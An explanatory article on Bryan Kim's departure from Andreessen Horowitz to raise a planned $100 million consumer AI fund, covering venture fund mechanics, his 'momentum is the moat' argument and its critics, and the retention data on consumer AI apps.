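# Bryan Kim's departure from Andreessen Horowitz and his planned $100 million consumer AI fund

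## What is known about Mido Capital, and how a venture fund works

Mido Capital is a venture capital firm that the investor Bryan Kim began setting up in 2026, after more than five years at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest such firms. Venture capital firms buy shares in young private companies, hoping that large gains on a few will cover the losses on the many that fail. Kim plans a first fund of around $100 million for early-stage startups, chiefly in consumer AI, meaning AI products for individuals rather than organisations. His best-known investment is ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices.

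Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in Silicon Valley in 2009, according to FF News' *About Andreessen Horowitz*. The firm backs technology companies from their earliest funding through late growth. It says in *About Us* that its latest fundraising totaled more than $15 billion, which it estimates was over 18% of all venture money allocated in the United States in 2025.

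### From the April announcement to the August report

Kim announced his exit in April 2026, thanking a16z's "consumer AI gang" and writing that it was "simply time to build". The Next Web's article *An a16z partner is leaving to raise $100m for consumer AI* (7 August 2026) is the source of these quotes and most of the public facts about the new fund.

His last day at the firm is uncertain. His a16z staff profile, *Bryan Kim*, still listed him as a partner on 20 June, though firms can be slow to update such pages. F4, a small website that tracks venture firms, listed him by 4 June as having left to launch an AI-focused fund, so at least the outline of the plan was public two months before the August coverage. By 23 June a16z had also brought in a new consumer partner, Josh Elman, so the firm will keep looking for consumer startups at the same time as Kim. Elman describes his earlier roles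 with companies such as the trading app Robinhood in a16z's *The world building doors are open again*.

In July, Kim filed formation papers in Delaware, where many American companies and funds register. The papers create a legal entity but do not show that anyone has invested in it. The Wall Street Journal then reported that he planned to raise around $100 million, and The Next Web relayed the report on 7 August. Kim did not comment, so the figure comes from the Journal's reporting alone.

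The press reported the fund in August. The Next Web's headline that month describes a partner who "is leaving", but the article calls Kim a former partner and dates his announcement to April. The $100 million is a target. A firm raises a fund through one or more closings, the dates on which investors sign binding commitments, and the final total can be above or below the target.

Kim came to investing from finance and operations. He studied economics and international relations at Carleton College, earned an MBA at Columbia, and started out in investment banking at Credit Suisse, where he advised technology companies on mergers and raising capital. According to a16z, he built a finance team of more than 70 people from scratch at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, worked on its stock market listing and on acquisitions such as Bitmoji, and ran the growth and product operations teams. He then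 became chief financial officer of Bungalow, a housing startup. The a16z profile leaves the order of these jobs unclear, but Slush's *Bryan Kim*, a startup conference's speaker page, puts Snap first. He was also a founding general partner of Uncommon Projects, a fund run by people with operating experience that invested in very young companies, so Mido is not the first fund he has helped start. The Org's *Bryan Kim*, an entry in an online staff directory, dates his arrival at a16z to November 2020. There he joined the consumer team and backed companies including ElevenLabs, Function Health and the invitations app Partiful.

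### What Mido has not disclosed

Nobody has said publicly who Mido's investors are, or whether it has any yet. Its terms, staff, first investments and how much Kim plans to invest in each company are also unknown. The Next Web describes its focus as early-stage consumer AI "and other startups", which leaves Kim plenty of room to invest outside consumer AI.

*Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes 224 Ventures, a new fund whose partners include the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Oriol Vinyals. The fund has more than $100 million in assets, invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in early-stage AI startups, and gets most of its money from AI insiders. Mido's target is about the same size, but there is no comparable information on how Kim would divide the money or who would supply it.

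While at a16z, Kim sat on the boards of Partiful and the video company Captions. He was also an observer at ElevenLabs and Function Health, which means he could attend board meetings but not vote. The Org lists him as a board member at ElevenLabs, but both a16z and Slush list him as an observer. An investment firm often holds such seats by contract and can pass them to a colleague. It is not public whether Kim has kept any of his.

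The next solid evidence may be a Form D, a short notice that US funds selling stakes privately usually file with the SEC, the federal securities regulator. It is due within 15 days of the first sale. Newest Business' *99 Startups Fund I LP*, a copy of the data from one such filing, shows what outsiders can learn. The fund sought $4.5 million, sold stakes for the full amount to 40 investors, and made its first sale on 22 March 2022. The entry names the people in charge, but not the investors or the fees they pay. A filing from Mido would probably omit the same details.

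By early December 2026, no closing, first investment or Form D for Mido had become public. That is only weak evidence that fundraising is slow. A fund with no signed investors has nothing to file, some managers lawfully avoid the form by relying on a different exemption, and new firms often make their first investments months before announcing them.

### Who supplies the money and who chooses the companies

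A venture fund is a pool of money that a firm raises once and invests in young companies. The firm pays the fund's investors back as those companies are sold or list on a stock market. The firm and the fund are separate. If Mido Capital lasts, it will raise a second fund some years after the first, possibly from different investors, and each fund's results will be measured on their own.

Most of the money comes from limited partners, who put money into the fund but do not choose its investments. They are typically pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families, and specialist firms that invest in other people's funds. Small funds also raise money from people who work in venture capital. Carles Reina, who leads ElevenLabs' commercial side, started one such fund, Baobab Ventures. Sifted reported that its limited partners include the investment firms Cendana Capital and Isomer Capital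 and partners at two other early-stage funds. Reina said the raise took about three months in a difficult market, and credited his early investments in companies such as Revolut and ElevenLabs. Kim can also cite an investment in ElevenLabs, though he made it with a16z's money, while Reina invested as an individual.

The general partner runs the fund and decides what it buys. In law this is normally a company set up for the purpose. For example, the filing for 99 Startups Fund I lists a separate entity called 99 Startups GP, LLC. "General partner" is also a job title for a senior investor, which Kim did not hold at a16z. In *The State of Consumer Tech in the Age of AI* (Kim, Acharya and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode about the consumer market, the firm billed Anish Acharya as a general partner and Kim as a partner. Mido would presumably give Kim the final say over a fund, which his title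 at a16z does not show he had there.

Limited partners commit a sum at the start, and the general partner collects it in portions as investments come up, usually over several years. A fund often runs for ten years or longer because a startup can take that long to be sold or go public. If Mido closes its fund in 2027, its limited partners may not know their final returns until the late 2030s.

Shares belong to the fund that bought them, even after an investor changes firms. The ElevenLabs shares that a16z bought during Kim's time there remain a16z's, and Mido's fund starts with no investments. Kim may be entitled to part of any profit on those shares under his agreement with a16z, the terms of which are private, but that money would go to him and not to Mido's limited partners.

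### Fees, carried interest and the few companies that matter

Managers earn money from a fund in two ways. The management fee is a yearly charge on the limited partners' money, often about 2%, which pays for salaries, offices and legal work. Carried interest, or "carry", is the managers' share of the profit, often 20%.

Take an invented fund of $50 million that charges 2% a year for ten years. The fees come to $10 million, which leaves $40 million to invest. Suppose the investments eventually bring in $150 million. The limited partners first get back the $50 million they paid in, fees included. Of the remaining $100 million the managers keep $20 million as carry and the limited partners receive $80 million, so that they end with $130 million, or 2.6 times their money. Had the investments brought in only $50 million, the managers would have earned their fees and no carry at all. (Real agreements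 vary. Many lower the fee in later years, and some require a minimum return before carry begins.)

The $150 million would probably not come evenly from the companies in the fund. Suppose the managers put $2 million into each of 20 startups. Ten fail and return nothing, six return $2 million each, three return $6 million each, and one returns $120 million, which is 80% of the proceeds. Without that company, the fund would bring in $30 million, and the limited partners would lose two-fifths of what they paid.

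Returns are skewed because an investor can lose no more than the price of the stake, while the gain has no fixed ceiling. Doubling the result of all six middling companies in the example would add $12 million, a tenth of what the single winner produced. Venture investors therefore tend to ask how large each startup could become if everything went well, and they accept a high rate of failure. The skew also makes a track record hard to judge, because one excellent investment can make a whole career successful, and it is difficult to tell from a single case how much was skill.

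Goodwater Capital, which bet on consumer startups when many investors thought the big opportunities there were over, is an example of how a firm can spread a fund of roughly Mido's intended size. It invested a $130 million fund in 16 companies, according to Fortune's *Goodwater Capital launches second consumer focused venture fund* (2017). That is an average of about $8 million per company before fees. One of the companies was Musical.ly, the music-video app that later became TikTok.

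### Funding rounds and dilution

Startups raise money in stages. A seed round usually pays for a first product and a few staff. Series A commonly follows once there is some sign that people want the product, and Series B pays for expansion. The boundaries are loose, and in AI the sums at each stage can be very large. ElevenLabs raised a $19 million Series A in June 2023 from a16z and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross (Smith, 2023, *Voice AI startup ElevenLabs raises $19m from a16z*). It raised an $80 million Series B seven months later. *Another AI unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) put the valuation at $1.1 billion, citing an unnamed source.

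In each round the company issues new shares, which reduces the percentage that earlier investors own. This is called dilution. If the $1.1 billion included the new $80 million, the Series B investors bought about 7.3% of ElevenLabs, and someone who had owned 10% beforehand owned about 9.3% afterwards. That stake was worth about $102 million on paper, so dilution does no harm by itself when the price is rising fast. But it adds up over several rounds. If a company sells a fifth of itself in each of three rounds, a 10% stake falls to about 5.1%.

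An early investor can avoid this by buying enough of the new shares in each round to keep its percentage steady. Many funds hold back part of their money to do this, so they make fewer first investments.

A private company's value "on paper" is the price that the latest buyers paid for a small part of it, scaled up to the whole company. Limited partners cannot spend that value. They receive money when the company is bought or goes public, or when the fund sells its shares to another investor, and the price then may be far from the last valuation.

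### Revenue, retention and moats

Investors in young software companies closely watch annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription or contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate. An app with 10,000 subscribers at $20 a month takes in $200,000 a month, so its ARR is $2.4 million, even if it is only eight weeks old. The company earns the full $2.4 million only if its customers stay for the year or others replace them.

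Retention is the share of users or paying customers who remain after a given time. If the same app loses 10% of its subscribers every month and signs up nobody new, 28% remain after a year, and its revenue for that year is about $1.4 million. Retention of users and retention of paying customers can differ widely, since people may keep an app on their phone long after they stop paying for it.

A company with good retention may still lose its customers to a rival with a better or cheaper product. Investors call a lasting advantage that prevents this a moat. A messaging app has one if people cannot leave without losing touch with their friends, and a photo service has a weaker one if moving ten years of pictures elsewhere is tedious. Many consumer AI startups have neither advantage, and they often rent their underlying model from a larger company that can sell a similar product itself. On the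 a16z podcast in June 2025, Kim and colleagues discussed the idea that speed and constant revision of the product may matter more for such startups than traditional moats.

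## Kim's argument that speed protects a consumer AI startup, and the replies

On 11 June 2025, five days after he and colleagues released that podcast, Kim published his own account of the idea in an essay, *In Consumer AI, Momentum Is the Moat*. Investors, including several of his a16z colleagues, were still arguing about it in the autumn. Kim has not commented on Mido, so the essay and the interviews he gave around its publication are the best guide to how he might choose companies there. But he was then investing from much larger funds, and some of his standards may have been specific to that job.

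### The case for speed

Kim argues that consumer AI has no moats at the moment. New models and tools arrive every month, and he thinks this makes it nearly impossible to build as slowly and methodically as companies did in the early years of smartphone apps. A startup might spend a year perfecting a photo editor, only for a new model that any rival can also rent to do the same job with no extra work.

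Kim thinks marketing is not much help either. Older methods, such as buying advertisements or tuning web pages to rank high in search results, can still produce a short burst of users, he writes, but in consumer AI they rarely bring people who stay. In his view, too many similar products launch at once, and the algorithms that decide what people see on social media are too fickle for the standard methods to work.

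In Kim's argument, a startup's remaining protection is how quickly it becomes known and then improves. Each release improves the product and gives the company something new to show people, which brings in more users. In Sourcery's *Bryan Kim, Partner at a16z, Reveals Why He Invested $15M Into Cluely*, an interview from soon after the essay, Kim added that attention helps a startup hire the best people and earn revenue, which lets it keep going. A competitor that copies last month's feature therefore faces a company with more staff, more money and a newer product, so the startup's lead can grow even though each feature is easy to copy.

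Kim also told Sourcery that shipping 20% more each week compounds. Taken literally, that would mean releasing about six times as much after ten weeks, and no team could keep up that growth for long. But a team that consistently shipped more than its rivals by a smaller margin would still pull ahead, provided the extra releases improved the product.

In the essay, Kim compares AI startups to pigeons shot into the sky in quick succession. Most barely leave the ground or soon level off, while a few break through the clouds and become widely known, though even those must keep flapping harder than the rest. This makes speed an odd kind of "moat", because a company that relies on it starts to lose its protection as soon as it slows down, whereas a messaging app can have a bad year and still keep its users. Kim made much the same point to Sourcery, saying that a startup in second place had better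 hope the leader is slowing.

Kim lists six ways to win attention early. One is to turn a hackathon, an event where programmers build something in a short time, into a public show. ElevenLabs held a global one in 2025. In a demo called Gibberlink, an AI voice detected that it was speaking to another AI, and their subsequent exchange spread across social media. People argued about machine self-awareness and how realistic the voices were, which gave ElevenLabs free publicity.

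Startups can also launch together. Captions joined with Runway, ElevenLabs and Hedra to offer a set of tools that takes a user from text to pictures to a voice, and each company reached the others' customers. Genspark, which makes an AI assistant, ran a cheaper campaign that invited people to find tasks that would break its product and shared $10,000 among those who found the most creative or revealing failures.

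Kim admits that he has no playbook, and he gives almost no numbers for what these stunts achieved. His one audience figure is more than half a million views for a launch video by the Chinese startup Manus, and he does not say how many viewers became users. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in ElevenLabs and Captions, so he was not a neutral judge of either.

### Kim's earlier work on retention

Two years earlier, Kim had taken a much more patient view of consumer apps. In *Do You Have Lightning In a Bottle?* (2023), he argued that a few early measurements tend to show whether a social app will stall at 10,000 active users or reach millions. He set out what he considered OK, good and great results for young social apps, and said a16z had private data on hundreds of them.

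| Measure | OK | Good | Great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth in users | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Daily users as a share of monthly users | 25% | 40% | 50% or more |
| Weekly users who are active on at least five days | 30% | 40% | 50% or more |
| New users who return on day 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| New users who return on day 7 | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| New users who return on day 30 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
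| New users who return in week 1 | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| New users who return in week 4 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The day-30 row counts only people who open the app on the 30th day. If 1,000 people join on 1 March and 200 of them open the app on 31 March, day-30 retention is 20%, however many opened it in between. Kim prefers this strict count because a looser one, which includes anyone who came back at any point up to that day, can hide a collapse in use. If half of the newcomers returned on the first day and nobody returned after that, the looser figure for day 7 would still be 50%.

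An app that starts with 1,000 users has about 8,900 after a year if it grows 20% a month, and about 130,000 if it grows 50% a month. Kim wanted nearly all of that growth to come without advertising, and he thought a startup should reconsider its approach if more than 10% to 20% of its early users came from paid marketing. He gave the most weight to retention, which he called the hardest measure to "game". At Snap he had found that raising day-30 retention by even 1% was a feat.

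He also warned founders that launching to a waiting list built on TikTok can bring in many users who are very active for days or weeks and then leave. The first users also often know the founders and want to support them. So Kim looked for a few thousand active users and, where possible, several successive groups of newcomers who had all reached day 30.

In *7 Ways AI-Native Companies Can Improve User Retention*, Kim (2024) applied the same thinking to AI products. He told their founders to treat retention as a core measure, even though many "tourists" try an AI tool and leave. One of his seven methods is to get people to the useful part of the product as fast as possible. Perplexity, an AI search engine, usually adopted new models on the day they were announced, and Kim credited this with keeping users. He also showed a chart of one conversational AI product whose retention rose as the underlying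 model improved. Kim therefore already saw speed as a way to keep users a year before the momentum essay.

### Whether the two views fit together

Much of the 2025 essay is compatible with the earlier work. Kim still judges marketing by whether users stay, and he concedes that early traction "only sticks if your product keeps up". Retention determines how many of the people drawn in by attention remain. If a viral clip brings 50,000 downloads, an app that retains 20% of users at day 30 keeps 10,000 of them, and an app that retains 5% keeps 2,500. A founder could follow both essays by staging a publicity stunt and then watching what the new users do.

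The conflict is over how long an investor should wait to see whether users stay. In October 2025 Kim posted that $2 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) in three months "used to be impressive", that "now we expect it within ten days", and that momentum was the only moat right now. For an app that charges $20 a month, $2 million of ARR means about 8,300 subscribers, or more than 800 new ones a day for ten days. A ten-day-old company would have no day-30 retention to show. A stunt is also likely to produce the kind of early spike that Kim had told founders to distrust. Two weeks after the essay, he had discussed virality itself as a moat in *Building Cluely* (Kim, Torenberg and Lee, 2025), a podcast episode about a startup known for provocative videos.

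Two of Kim's colleagues, Moore and Andrusko (2025), explain the pressure to move quickly in *What "Working" Means in the Era of AI Apps*. The median consumer AI company in their sample raised its Series A within eight months of first charging customers. At that stage, a16z often had no more than a year of data on use and retention. Moore and Andrusko wrote that speed was "becoming a moat", but also that fast growth would not persuade investors in later rounds to overlook customer losses.

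Kim had already said in the Sourcery interview that he still thought product and retention mattered, but that the lessons of the internet and mobile eras apply a little differently when everything moves so fast. He said he looks at a young company's growth in usage or revenue, the retention and quality of its revenue, and how fast the team ships. He still considers retention, but in 2023 it had been the measure that mattered most.

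In his 2026 remarks, Kim again puts more emphasis on measurement. In *Investing in Hilbert* (Kim, da Costa and Chen, 2026), which a16z published the month he announced his departure, he and two colleagues wrote that when companies run growth badly, strategy is almost never the reason. They blamed "plumbing", meaning data too tangled to show whether a campaign worked. Buteau, who compiled Kim's remarks, quotes him as saying on a podcast that June that the core issue is whether you understand why people use the product.

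In a March interview with Forbes Israel, according to the same compilation, Kim asked what retention even means when AI agents start to use products. An agent might open an app every day for an owner who has forgotten about it, and an investor would then learn little from counts of daily visits. Kim said in the interview that he was drawn to founders on the "bleeding edge". He also applied a much older test than momentum, saying that a good business repeatedly brings customers results at a margin that makes sense to both sides.

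### The replies

The October post drew sharper criticism than the essay because it was blunter. In *2M ARR in Ten Days The New AI Standard VCs Demand*, Walker (2025) asked who the post meant by "we". Walker leads the data research team at Carta, which makes software that startups use to track who owns their shares. Walker took "we" to mean very large funds that back AI companies in San Francisco, and estimated that about 95% of venture funds are smaller than that. Mido would be one of those smaller funds.

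Kyle Harrison, an investor, wrote a longer reply in Investing 101's *Momentum != Moat* ("!=" means "does not equal"). He argues that fast revenue attracts imitators. When a startup reaches a few million dollars of ARR in record time, other founders conclude that they can do the same, and investors put large sums behind them. In AI coding tools, his example, Cursor had reached $1 billion of ARR, but Lovable, Windsurf and Devin had also passed $100 million. Most of these companies were paying Anthropic heavily for computing, and they then had to spend on sales and marketing to win customers from one another.

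Harrison's figures show that imitation makes a market expensive, but not that the leader loses its place. Cursor was still well ahead, so Kim could cite the same market in his favor.

Revenue gained in ten days can be lost just as quickly. Harrison's example is OpenSea, a marketplace for NFTs (digital certificates of ownership, often for art or collectibles). It took in $122 million a month at its peak in 2021 and raised money at a valuation of $13.3 billion. Then the market collapsed. By the time Harrison wrote, its revenue was running at about $365 million a year, a quarter of the peak rate, and the investors who had paid the top price had marked down their stakes.

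OpenSea is a good warning about paying boom prices, but it is weaker evidence against speed. Its whole market shrank, and a slower company selling the same thing would presumably have shrunk too. OpenSea also had one of the moats that Kim's critics recommend, a marketplace where buyers and sellers attract each other, and this did not protect it when people stopped buying.

Harrison's stronger objection to the ten-day standard is about what startups count as ARR. He says some count free trials as revenue and annualize it, or in effect sell $2 for $1. Neither kind of growth shows that people will pay enough to cover the product's cost. Examining revenue retention and quality, which interest Kim, should eventually reveal both problems, but probably not within ten days.

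He blames this on the size of the funds. He argues that a firm with billions to invest needs enormous successes, so it pushes every startup to grow at a pace few can sustain. By that standard, he says, Wealthfront would count as a failure, though the 17-year-old company has $308 million in revenue and $123 million in net income. This overstates Kim's position, because Kim set an expectation for early growth and did not dismiss every slower business. Still, Kim told Sourcery that the size of a16z's fund determined how much of a company it had to own and how big it had to believe the company could become. With $100 million, Kim could do well from smaller successes, and he may relax the standard at Mido.

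Slow Ventures, another venture firm, objected that people were confusing momentum with speed. In physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and the firm uses "mass" to mean the importance of the work, so a startup that releases trivial features every week has speed but no momentum. Slow thinks much of the growth in AI is "manufactured velocity", helped by very thin margins, the illusion of unlimited budgets and some questionable numbers. It also sees one good reason for fast growth: AI companies can sell finished work, while older software companies sold features or access.

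The longer post behind that piece, 99d's *Momentum is not speed*, grants that speed is necessary and that early companies have no moats. Kim would agree with both points. But "mass" is hard to measure in a two-month-old company. Slow says that real momentum reinforces itself and the empty kind does not last, but an investor can only see later which kind a company had. Margins are a more practical clue, since a startup that loses money on every customer can buy growth until its funding runs out.

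The most quoted reply came from Alex Immerman, a partner on a16z's growth team, who wrote that momentum "isn't the moat; it's the boat" that gets a company to the island where it can build a fortress. He agreed that there are no moats at the early stage where Kim invests, but held that the lasting advantages are the same as ever: a trusted brand, data that nobody else has, costs that fall as the company grows, products that are hard to leave, and products that improve as more people join. Immerman and George repeated the point at the end of 2025 in *Moats Before (Gross) Margins*, using ChatGPT as an example. They credit it with a brand that consumers treat as synonymous with AI, and with growing network effects from its memory and its connections to other services.

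Two more a16z partners, Haber and Rampell, explain in *Why AI moats still matter (and how they've changed)* why a moat is so hard to see at the start. In their example, a fraud-detection company that has served four customers is no better than one that has served three, but a company with records on 4 billion people has a real edge over one with records on 1 billion. AI makes software easy to build, so more competitors now enter the early stage and fewer get through it. Rampell thinks momentum gives a startup the best chance of reaching the size at which a moat appears, though he would not call momentum a moat "per se". Tunguz, in *What if there is no moat?*, likewise argues that application companies win with advantages earned over years, such as brand and scale.

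Kim's clarification brings his view close to Immerman's. According to Harrison, Kim explained that early attention matters because it gives a startup the right to build more traditional moats later. He had told Sourcery that it "gives you the right to fight another day". The slogan has spread more widely than this qualification. For example, the podcast directory Poddtoppen lists an interview that introduces Kim through his "Momentum is the Moat" philosophy and describes speed as the most important defense a company can have.

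Immerman thinks a startup has to turn its lead into an advantage that would survive a slow year, and an investor can ask early on what that advantage will be. For a group-planning app, it might be that users' friends are on it. In Kim's essay, though, the leader can stay ahead just by continuing to ship faster than everyone else, and an investor who believes that has less reason to ask.

### Whether early speed predicts a lasting lead

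Kim and those who replied to him agree that a consumer AI startup has to move quickly. They disagree about what an investor can infer from a fast start. It may predict a lasting advantage, or it may be common to both the few startups that survive and the many that fail.

Kim names Perplexity, Lovable, Replit and ElevenLabs as companies that understood momentum and were pulling away. All four were already ahead when he wrote, and he does not list the startups that moved as fast and faded. Without them, readers cannot tell whether speed improved a startup's chances. In a hypothetical group of 100 startups, ten become lasting businesses, and eight of those ten grew very fast in their first year. The list of winners would look the same whether 40 or 80 of the 100 grew that fast. If 40 did, 20% of the fast companies succeeded, against about 3% of the rest, and speed was a valuable signal. If 80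 did, the success rate was 10% for fast and slow companies alike, and speed did not predict success.

Fast growth has become common enough to make the bleaker case plausible. Reaching $1 million of ARR in the first year was once the mark of an excellent startup selling to businesses. Moore and Andrusko now put it at the lower end of what they see, and the median consumer company in their sample reached $4.2 million. They sampled companies that a16z had spent significant time with, so ordinary startups probably grow more slowly. But a firm like a16z has to choose among such companies, and speed may no longer distinguish the good ones.

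Early retention can mislead as well. In *Retention Is All You Need*, Rodriguez and Immerman (2025) advise founders to measure retention from month 3, once most of the customers who were only trying the product have left, by comparing a group's revenue in month 12 with its revenue in month 3. If a group of customers pays $100,000 at the start, $50,000 in month 3 and $45,000 in month 12, the result is 90%, even though more than half of the original revenue has gone. The strong results they report come from dozens of leading AI companies, so they don't show how less successful startups perform. A startup that raises its Series A after eight months of sales also can't use this measure, because it doesn't yet have month-12 revenue.

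*The Cinderella "Glass Slipper" Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) comes closer to testing whether being early helps. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use hundreds of AI models. Of the developers who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, almost 35% were still using it five months later. About 40% of those who started using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May were still using it in the fourth month. Developers who started using either model in the autumn left much faster. Two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, never gained a loyal group of early users, which Aubakirova attributes to neither being a clear advance on existing models.

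This partly supports Kim's argument. A company that arrives early with a better product may keep its first users long after the excitement fades. But a launch was not enough without the better product. Developers also build their own software around a model, which gives them a reason to stay that someone with a $20 subscription lacks. And the first users may have been more committed to begin with.

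In a16z's podcast episode *Where Does Consumer AI Stand at the End of 2025?* (2025), Kim and his colleagues discussed why consumer AI seemed to be heading toward markets where one company takes most of the business. Immerman made a similar point about technology in general in Sourcery's *Inside a16z's $22B AUM Growth Fund*. In such markets, the reward for spotting a leader early could be very large, but that does not make the company that is fastest in its second month any more likely to lead in its fifth year.

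An investor can profit from using speed as a signal without knowing why it works, but a founder who copies the stunts needs speed to cause success. Kim addresses much of the essay to founders, yet he offers no evidence that separates the effect of speed from that of a good team or a product people wanted anyway. Mido's difficulty is that other investors can see rapid growth too and, as Harrison points out, pay more for it. Even if growth reliably predicts success, a company can be a poor investment at a high enough price. Kim would have to find fast companies before others do, or judge better than they can which ones will keep their customers.

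## Whether consumer AI startups can last beside the large assistants

A consumer AI startup has to keep its customers even though general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer many of those customers something similar, often for free. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make these assistants, also supply the models that many startups pay to use.

Renting models also gives startups an opportunity, because the models keep getting better and cheaper, and a small team can now build things that once required a research lab. The Next Web describes Kim's fund as a bet on companies that build on inexpensive AI rather than supply it. People also pay for AI products early. Consumer startups used to wait until they had millions of users and then sell advertising, as Moore and Andrusko point out, whereas many AI apps charge from the start. A product designed around one task may also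 do it better than a general-purpose chatbot.

Skeptics reply that the large assistants already have the users, and that the companies behind them can copy a popular feature and give it away for longer than a startup can afford to.

### The assistants' lead

According to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking that a16z updates about twice a year, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, over 10% of the world's population. The ranking combines outside estimates of web visits and monthly mobile users for January 2026. ChatGPT had 2.7 times Gemini's web traffic and 2.5 times its monthly mobile users. It also had four times as many paying subscribers in the United States as Gemini and eight times as many as Claude, though both rivals had more than tripled theirs in a year.

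Most people use only one assistant. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reported that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. Moore and Moore, both a16z investors, concluded that the race among assistants might be "winner take most". Loyalty has since weakened a little, and by early 2026 about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also used Gemini in a given week.

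Kim and his colleagues discussed this tendency across consumer AI on a16z's year-end podcast, but the evidence is much stronger for assistants than for other products. Someone who pays for ChatGPT has little reason to buy Gemini, which does nearly the same things, but might pay for an app that makes songs. The 9% figure covers only four products, so it does not count that person.

Assistants are also becoming harder to leave. Moore argues that an assistant gives better answers the more it knows about someone, which leads that person to use it more. In January 2026 Google began letting Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. A new travel app would have to ask the user for a hotel booking that Gemini can already find.

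The wider market also seems to be settling. The August 2025 edition of *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025) listed 11 newcomers among the top 50 websites, down from 17 in March. The mobile list had 14, partly because the app stores had acted against ChatGPT imitations and made room for more original apps.

### What happens when an assistant adds the feature

Image generation is the best test so far. In September 2023, seven of the nine creative tools on a16z's web list were image generators. By January 2026, only three of seven were, and Midjourney had fallen from the top ten to 46th. Moore blames bundling, saying that once ChatGPT and Gemini could make good pictures themselves, a separate image product had to offer much more. Google's Nano Banana image model brought Gemini 10 million new users in its first week.

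The list does not measure revenue, so a product can fall in the ranking without losing revenue. This edition also admitted older products that now rely on AI, such as Canva and Notion, which pushed others down. But Moore names only six such additions, far too few to explain Midjourney's drop. The remaining image generators tend to serve particular creative communities, which may be a good business but is a smaller one than making pictures for everybody.

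Music and voice products have held up better. Suno, which generates songs, stayed in 15th place, and ElevenLabs has appeared in every edition. Moore says this is because the large companies have concentrated on images and, increasingly, video, and because voice cloning and dubbing are too specialized to copy as a minor feature. But Google or OpenAI could turn to music next year. ElevenLabs is also an imperfect example of a lasting consumer product, since it has moved toward business customers.

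Still, the large companies often fail at consumer products outside their main apps. OpenAI released its video generator Sora as a separate social app in September 2025. It spent 20 days at the top of the US App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. But outside estimates put its day-30 retention below 8%, and in Kim's 2023 benchmarks, 20% was only OK for a social app. In March 2026 Moore reported that about 3 million people still used Sora on their phones each day, mostly to make videos to post elsewhere.

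OpenAI also added group chats, shopping research and a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025. Moore and Moore judge that none of these new experiences truly caught on, and they blame the difficulty of fitting a first-class product into a chat window. OpenAI can get almost any of its 900 million users to try a feature once, but it still has to make features they come back to. Moore and Moore see these failures as an opening for startups such as Suno and Gamma, which makes presentations. Their firm invests in such companies, so they have a reason to be hopeful, but the failures they describe are hard to dismiss.

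The assistants might bring startups customers. By late February 2026, ChatGPT's directory of outside apps had 220 entries, more than 85 of them in areas such as travel, shopping, food and health. A startup listed there could reach people without buying advertisements. But it would depend on OpenAI for those customers, and Moore thinks a natural next step for OpenAI would be to take a share of each transaction.

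Few startups have taken these openings so far. Temkin (2025) reported in *VCs discuss why most consumer AI startups still lack staying power* that most AI startups still made their money from businesses three years into the boom, and that most specialized consumer apps had yet to catch on.

### What people pay, and how long they stay

The most encouraging revenue figure comes from Moore and Andrusko's sample, in which the median consumer company reached $4.2 million in annual recurring revenue in its first year. A company charging $20 a month would need 17,500 subscribers to reach that.

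The sample covers only companies that a16z was already following, so it probably leaves out those whose founders gave up after selling $50,000 of subscriptions. A third of the consumer companies had also raised significant funding to train their own models, which few new startups can do. Moore and Andrusko say that revenue at many of these companies jumps when a new model comes out and can then level off, so ARR measured just after a release may not predict the following year's revenue well.

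They also report that people who pay for consumer AI products stay as long as customers of older ones did. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026*, which uses a much larger dataset, suggests the opposite. It covers more than 115,000 mobile apps that manage subscriptions with the company's software and have over $16 billion in revenue. RevenueCat says it handles about 20% of all subscription-app revenue, according to PPC Land. The report classes an app as AI-powered if AI provides its main value, and about 27% of the apps meet that definition.

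| Median app | AI apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads that lead to a paid subscription | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Revenue per paying customer in the first 30 days | $18.92 | $13.59 |
| Revenue per paying customer in the first year | $30.16 | $21.37 |
| Monthly subscriptions still active after 12 months | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Annual subscriptions still active after 12 months | 21.1% | 30.7% |
| Subscriptions refunded in the first billing period | 4.2% | 3.5% |

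AI apps are better than other apps at getting people to pay but worse at keeping them. Even with the extra cancellations, they bring in 41% more revenue per paying customer over the first year. That difference is only about $9, so an AI app loses its advantage if it spends that much more than another app on computing for each customer over the year.

The weaker retention may have as much to do with the kind of app as with AI. About 61% of photo and video apps are AI-powered, and someone who wants a professional headshot may need only one. AI apps also tend to be newer. In a separate 2026 study, RevenueCat ranked 3,519 AI apps by how well they kept subscribers over a year. Apps launched in 2024 or later were much more common in the bottom 30% than in the top 30%.

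Retention varied more among AI apps than between AI apps and other apps. On monthly plans, the top group kept 10.9% of subscriptions for a year and the bottom group kept 1.6%. Much of that difference arose at the first renewal, when 57.9% of subscribers to the top group's apps stayed, against 30.2% for the bottom group. The top group also beat the 9.5% average for apps without AI, but RevenueCat chose the group for its retention, so a fairer comparison would be with the best 30% of other apps. Still, some AI products clearly keep their customers, and a16z may have been looking at companies like these.

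Apps in the bottom group were more likely to skip free trials, charge higher prices and sell weekly subscriptions. RevenueCat's researchers thought this looked like a way to turn a burst of attention into quick revenue. An investor who uses momentum as a signal, as Kim has, could easily mistake such an app for a lasting business in its second month.

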